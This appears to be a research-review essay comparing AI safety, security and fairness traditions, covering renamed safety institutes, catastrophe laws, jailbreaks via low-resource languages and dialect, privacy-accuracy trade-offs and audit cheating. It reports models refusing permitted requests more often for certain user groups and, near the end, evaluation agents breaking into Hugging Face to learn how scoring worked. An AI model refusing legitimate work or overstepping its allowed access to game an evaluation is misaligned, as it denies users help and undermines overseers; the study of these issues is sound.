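On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The new name dropped "safety" without adding "security". Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

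Security nevertheless dominates the new centre's list of tasks. The US Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the centre to check foreign competitors' AI systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The statement does not mention bias. It also omits loss of control over American models, a risk that might be hard to demonstrate before it happens.

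Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Paulo Carvao of Harvard, in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics* (2025), saw a choice between two visions of government and described a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". There is some evidence for each view. The centre stayed within NIST, the same standards agency, and continued to test models under voluntary agreements with companies, but it also became the industry's main contact in the government.

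In December 2025 the institutes' shared network also dropped "safety" from its name, changing from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A name based on methods also lets members cooperate without agreeing on which harms matter most.

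### State laws about catastrophe

US state legislators have tended to use the catastrophe definition. Wang compares an early example, California's SB 1047, with the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The blueprint treated discrimination as part of safety, while the bill was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A biased hiring model that could never help anyone build a weapon would be unsafe under the blueprint but safe under the bill.

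Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which relies more on transparency. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
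- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they manage these risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The law therefore covers three of the four cases, at least when the danger is great enough. It does not cover the hiring tool, although the United States has separate laws against employment discrimination.

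New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from such weapons or from a model's own criminal conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

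The table applies the four cases to the official documents:

| | Biased hiring tool | Jailbreak for weapons advice | Stolen model | Disobedient agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF programme, 2023 | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |
| UK institute, 2023 | Yes, if it uses an advanced model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK institute, 2025 | No | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| CAISI, 2025 | Not named | Yes | Partly, through security guidelines | Only hidden behaviour in foreign systems |
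| SB 53, 2025 | No | If a catastrophe could follow | If a catastrophe could follow | If a catastrophe could follow |

Companies also define safety through the problems they pay people to report. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, covers misuse and attacks on agents but does not list bias.

### Why did governments change the word?

Elections are the simplest explanation for the American change. The Biden administration created the institute, and Lutnick announced its replacement "under the direction of President Trump". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also treated the change as a sign of the new administration's emphasis on innovation.

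Britain had also changed government in July 2024, but from right to left, so a move to the right cannot explain both decisions. The British government announced the change less than a month after Trump took office, which suggests but does not prove that it wanted to stay close to the new American government. In his statement, Kyle praised US companies for taking security risks seriously and also insisted on testing models from every country.

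The Center for AI Policy offers two further reasons. Governments increasingly see technology as a source of national power, and some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United States. There is good evidence of the interest in national power. Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference, and the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing. In Washington, Lutnick's department wanted the centre to compare American systems with those of adversaries. The partisan explanation fits the references to censorship and freedom of speech, but it is harder to prove because officials seldom admit avoiding a word for political reasons.

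Commercial interests probably mattered too. The British announcement had economic growth in its title and included an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. This shows that ministers wanted to work with AI companies, but not that any company asked them to drop bias as a concern. Anthropic tests its own models for bias.

Kyle's letter gives a more direct reason, a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. Testing for cyberattacks becomes more urgent when a model can help with one, whatever the government calls its institute. This explains why the institute gave weapons and hacking higher priority, but not why it had to drop bias. It could have kept a small team on bias unless money or staff were short, or ministers wanted to avoid the subject.

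Growing AI capability better explains the renewed attention to human control in 2026. Burnham also told the committee that the people behind a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week seemed to have had help from AI. However, Burnham was not prime minister in 2025, so politics and technology again changed together.

The influence of the two research cultures is clearer in the founding plan of 2023 than in the later changes. The plan defined "sociotechnical" and proposed tests for discrimination, as fairness researchers would, and it mentioned red teaming and adversarial machine learning, as security researchers would. In 2025 ministers removed the fairness part, but their explanations cited national security, public expectations and Bengio's report rather than research on attacks against AI systems. Security researchers may have advised officials in private. Drafts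 of the announcement, or interviews with its writers, could show whether they did and who proposed leaving out bias.

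## What each tradition tends to miss

Britain's government took bias off its AI institute's agenda in 2025, but the institute kept testing safeguards. Such a test may show that one jailbreak attempt in ten succeeds, but not which users the model protects poorly or refuses without good reason. Critics fault security researchers for reporting overall rates that don't show who is harmed by the failures. They fault fairness researchers for trusting the companies they examine.

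### Guardrails in other languages

In an early experiment on GPT-4, researchers translated forbidden requests into languages with little training text. They got past the guardrails 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% in widely used languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

A later test found a smaller gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how official bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. People judged whether each reply was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Other languages tended to lag slightly behind English, but all stayed within about 10–15% of the English result.

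Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. But English replies were not always best. On requests for private information, they were about 8 points worse than replies in the best other language for one model, and about 14 points worse for the other. Small differences mean little because the testers ran most languages only once and had few people to check each language.

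Safety training can also make a model less useful, and Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured who bears that cost. They took four open-weight models and made a second version of each by removing the part of its weights most responsible for refusing. Both versions then answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages. Another AI model picked the more helpful answer. For each language L:

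cost in L = share of comparisons won by the version without safeguards

extra cost in L = cost in L − cost in English

Comparing two versions of one model separates the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in a language such as Thai. Yoon and colleagues also checked the AI judge against human opinion. This check matters because a judge that guesses more often in Thai would pull the Thai figure towards 50%, whatever the true effect of the training.

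Safety training reduced the models' usefulness more in most of the other languages than in English, and in many of them it also provided less protection. Qwen3 seemed to lose very little usefulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to engage in them. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers but still lost more usefulness in most of the models. On two of the three sets of questions, refusals explained little of the difference. The models answered, but with less detail and fewer practical steps, which a count of refusals would miss.

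Security research can catch weak guardrails in Kiswahili, but it tends to miss excessive caution. Anyone can translate a request into Kiswahili, so a weak guardrail in that language endangers people everywhere, and a worst-case test that includes Kiswahili gives that weakness full weight. Jailbreak research exposed the gap in GPT-4's guardrails. Excessive caution affects only the Kiswahili speaker, who gets a less informative answer. It doesn't help attackers, so a researcher looking for successful attacks has no reason to measure it.

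### Refusing some users more often

A model can also treat people differently within one language. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added short invented biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.61% without a biography. Some of its refusals mocked the user's speech. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused such users no more often than anyone else, so the problem was specific to Claude 3 Opus and not a general effect of guardrails.

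*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was described as young, female or Asian-American. Even the user's favourite American football team affected how often it refused.

These models are now old, but the question is still open. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, FAccT 2026) reported on more than 24,000 responses from two newer open-weight models that were asked to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Compared with users who said they were white, Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who said they were Black and 1.8 points less likely to refuse users who said they were Singaporean. The other model, Qwen 3, never refused.

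Haq and Saldías counted any failure to complete the sentence as a refusal. Of the 1,743 cases, only 38 were outright refusals, and most of the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Because each prompt was an unfinished sentence, some of these replies may reflect confusion rather than caution. But confusion should not depend on the user's race, and the same sentence often got a completion for one user and an evasion for another.

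The paper's most striking claim has weaker support. Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which users who write in African-American English or Singlish avoid refusals. Their African-American English prompts drew 116 evasions, far fewer than the 630 that followed the statement "I'm Black". But standard English prompts with no personal details drew only 95, so leaving out the self-description explains the drop at least as well as the dialect does. The Singlish prompts drew 16 evasions, which supports the claim better.

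A model may also protect some groups from abuse better than others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models often guarded prominent racial and religious groups more strongly than disabled people. Some models also refused harmless requests simply because they mentioned a religion or ethnic group. An overall toxicity score would show neither problem.

### What privacy can cost small groups

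Security researchers also try to protect the people whose data a model learned from. An attacker may be able to tell from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way. Take two training sets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. Training is differentially private if, whichever of the two sets comes first:

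P(model in S, first set) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, second set) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less the finished model can reveal about any one record.

In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model so that it handles that example better. The usual method of private training shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise.

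In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one experiment, they trained a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500.

| | Accuracy on 2s (common) | Accuracy on 8s (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 97% |
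| Private training | 98% | 77% |

A network trained on few examples of a digit learns it slowly, so each example produces a large gradient, or correction. Early in training, the average gradient for the rare digit, 8, had a length of 12, while those for the common digits were below 3. With a limit of 1, clipping would shrink a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its size and one of length 3 to a third. The noise then obscures more of what is left. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and clipping and noise together reduced it to 77%.

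The same thing happened when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to guess sex from photographs of 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. It also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in standard English. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a small loss of accuracy and miss the larger loss for these groups, much like the engineer in the invented example of an assistant who overlooked the one badly served language.

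Other researchers replied in 2023 that careless tuning might be to blame. Engineers had often chosen settings such as the learning rate for the ordinary model and reused them for the private one. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on six datasets. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Choosing settings for the private model narrowed the gap on two of those four, and on one of the two the gap was then no worse than with ordinary training. Better tuning is therefore worth doing, but it does not reliably narrow the gap.

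Group size, too, only partly explains which groups private training harms most. In the 2019 study, a network trained privately on nature photographs recognised reptiles well, although relatively few appeared in its training data. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026), a group's share of the data likewise did not fully predict how much quality it lost in privately trained image generators. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the loss also depends on clipping and on how strongly a group's distinguishing features show up in the data.

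The evidence for language models is thin. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared two ordinary models with VaultGemma, the only public language model they knew of that was pretrained entirely with differential privacy. VaultGemma tended to assign lower probabilities to stereotyped sentences, but it was not reliably less biased when writing text, answering questions or making decisions about people. Because the study had only one private model to test, it is unclear how far these results generalize.

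### Audits that assume an honest company

Fairness researchers usually ask how a system treats people rather than whether its owner is hiding something. But a company that faces a fine for discrimination has a motive to cheat. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) uses Volkswagen as a warning. The company built cars that recognised an emissions test and ran cleanly only during the test.

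One target is the software auditors use to find out why a model made a decision. Tools such as LIME and SHAP alter a person's details many times and measure how the model's answer changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) built a classifier that judges real people by race but recognises the altered records, which look slightly unnatural, and applies a harmless rule to them. The tools then report innocent reasons for racist decisions. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result and found that some combinations of the two tools were much better at revealing the bias. A security researcher would next ask whether those combinations still reveal it when a classifier is designed to fool them.

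A company can also choose flattering data. Many auditors compare the shares of two groups that get a favourable decision:

impact ratio = lower share ÷ higher share

A common rule requires the hiring rate for women to be at least 0.8 times the rate for men. If a firm hires 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, its ratio is 0.6 and it fails. But if the firm picks the records that the auditor sees, it can raise the ratio by including more of the women it hired. Lafargue and colleagues found how to reach the required ratio with the smallest possible change to the data, so that the sample still looks typical. They then tried several statistical tests that a regulator with access to all the records could use to detect the manipulation. Some manipulated samples passed, which is a good reason to let the auditor draw the sample.

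Drawing the sample does not help if the company replaces the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage it could then do. The new model has to repeat the decisions that the auditor checked but can change all the others. Let B be the number of decisions she checks and s the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions that the company would reverse to favour one group, by accepting its rejected members and rejecting the other group's accepted ones. The company can widen the gap between the groups' acceptance rates by at least:

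(N − B) ÷ s

Suppose a bank lends to 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, and an auditor checks 200 decisions. The bank would like to accept the 500 rejected men and reject the 500 accepted women, so N is 1,000. Even if the auditor guesses this plan and checks 100 of those men and 100 of those women, the bank can reverse the other 800 decisions. It then lends to 900 men and 100 women, so the gap grows from zero to 80 percentage points. To rule this out, the auditor would have to check all 1,000 decisions that the bank wants to reverse.

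This is a worst case, because the bank knows which decisions she checked and can alter any other. When Verma and colleagues tried it with actual classifiers, the gap grew less than the formula predicts. They also cite a partial defence, in which an auditor who knows something about the correct answers that the company does not can catch some manipulation. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops this idea. Rather like a cryptographic key, the auditor's knowledge stops helping once the company learns it.

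Fairness researchers can point out that Gender Shades, their best-known audit, was hard to cheat because the companies learned of it only after the tests. The risk of cheating is greater in official audits, where the company knows the date and supplies the data. Studies of audit cheating also show what a dishonest company could do, but not how many companies do it. Gilmer and colleagues made the same complaint about research on attacks against image classifiers, which they said assumed unrealistic attackers.

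Outsiders can also interfere by planting misleading examples in the training data, which is called a poisoning attack. David Solans, Battista Biggio and Carlos Castillo showed in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that an attacker can design examples that make a classifier treat groups less equally, even without full access to the classifier. An ordinary fairness test could still detect the disparity, but the auditor would probably blame past discrimination. The company might then spend months correcting its historical records while the attacker kept adding false ones.

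### Growing capability and the charge of distraction

Critics also say that fairness researchers were slow to take growing capability seriously, and there is some evidence for this. Weidinger and colleagues left more distant risks out of their taxonomy. Bender and colleagues criticised larger models mainly for their data, their energy use and the risk that they might demean people, and neither group prepared readers for agents that can break into computers.

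The usual criticism is that attention to speculative risks draws attention away from present ones. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and a colleague replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored actual harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the wider dispute as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention.

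Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this answer in *Existential risk narratives about artificial intelligence do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. They became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, but it does not cover officials and donors, who have fixed budgets and may have to choose between the two.

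Ministers did choose between risks when they set priorities for Britain's AI institute, and they chose others over bias. But most of the dangers that the government named instead, such as fraud and cyberattacks, were already happening, so speculation about superintelligence was not the main thing that displaced bias. The word "speculative" also fits less well now, because models have acquired some of the abilities that people argued about in 2023. A fairness researcher can still reasonably object that the growth of another risk doesn't make discrimination any less harmful.

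Such disputes often end with one group handling fairness and the other handling alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that problems that fall under neither can then go unnoticed.

### Cases that fit neither tradition

Suppose a man tells a chatbot every night that his neighbours are sending him coded messages, and the chatbot agrees. He is not attacking it, and he never asks for anything forbidden. The chatbot would agree with anyone else too, so a comparison between groups might find no difference.

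Lawsuits now allege harm of this kind. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and either assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. They also say that OpenAI presented the product as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

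Common safety tests are poorly suited to such cases. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises multilingual safety benchmarks for checking only whether a model refuses. These benchmarks miss what it calls "conversational collusion", where the model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. To detect this, a tester would have to follow a long conversation and judge whether the chatbot was leaving the user worse off.

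Neither tradition ignored the problem completely. Weidinger and colleagues listed excessive trust in chatbots as a risk, and content moderators have long dealt with self-harm. Fairness researchers could also treat children or people with a mental illness as groups and compare how chatbots affect them. This comparison might show who is most vulnerable, but a chatbot that harmed every group equally would still pass it.

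Alignment researchers have a plausible explanation of the cause. If people prefer answers that agree with them, training on their preferences will reward agreement. Researchers already test for this, which they call sycophancy. But the policies that grew out of the alignment tradition concentrate on catastrophe. One person's suicide falls far below the thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework and California's SB 53. Even a hundred separate suicides would fall below the California law's threshold, because it counts only deaths in a single incident.

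A model can also act against the people who run it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently more to learn how the evaluation was scored than to steal the answers.

A conventional threat model doesn't cover this, because the attacker is the agent itself rather than the user or an outsider. Security researchers can adapt by treating the agent as an untrusted insider and limiting what it can do alone, as a bank does with its employees. A fairness researcher would notice that the victim was a third party who had no say in the test. The basic fault, though, is the alignment tradition's own subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described it in 2016, using an imaginary robot that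 covered up a mess to earn its reward, but that did not give developers a reliable way to prevent it.

### Studies that combine the traditions

Some researchers now use one tradition's methods to answer the other's questions. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) attacks models to find out whose presence in the training data is easiest to detect, then compares the risk between groups. Some groups were more exposed than others, even under differential privacy. A modified training method narrowed the difference, and in over 90% of cases it did so without increasing the risk for the groups already better protected. But it slightly reduced accuracy and did not address existing unfairness in the model's decisions. A developer who wants both equal privacy and equal accuracy has to test for each.

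*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines refusals, which safety researchers count but seldom compare between groups. Bias researchers often delete them before scoring, since a refusal contains little to score. Kashif and colleagues asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example whether they would rent the person a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. When the question was what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 times for North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans. The other two models never refused.

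They then gave the refusals to seven tools for detecting bias, and none of them identified the difference. One tool counts words from a list of biased terms. It scored answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as high as answers about Americans. Adding the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains no biased words. The group that the model refused more often therefore looked better treated. A second word-list tool seemed to detect the problem, but only because it split "can't" in two and counted "can" as a hurtful word.

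The AI models that served as judges did no better. Some flagged nearly everything, and the more selective ones mostly rated refusals as unbiased. Even a better judge couldn't detect that a model refuses prompts about one group more often than another, because it reads one answer at a time. Only one small model refused in these tests, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other models. Kashif and colleagues recommend that auditors report each group's refusal rate next to the bias score for the remaining answers. Safety testers already count refusals, so they would only need to record which group each prompt is about.
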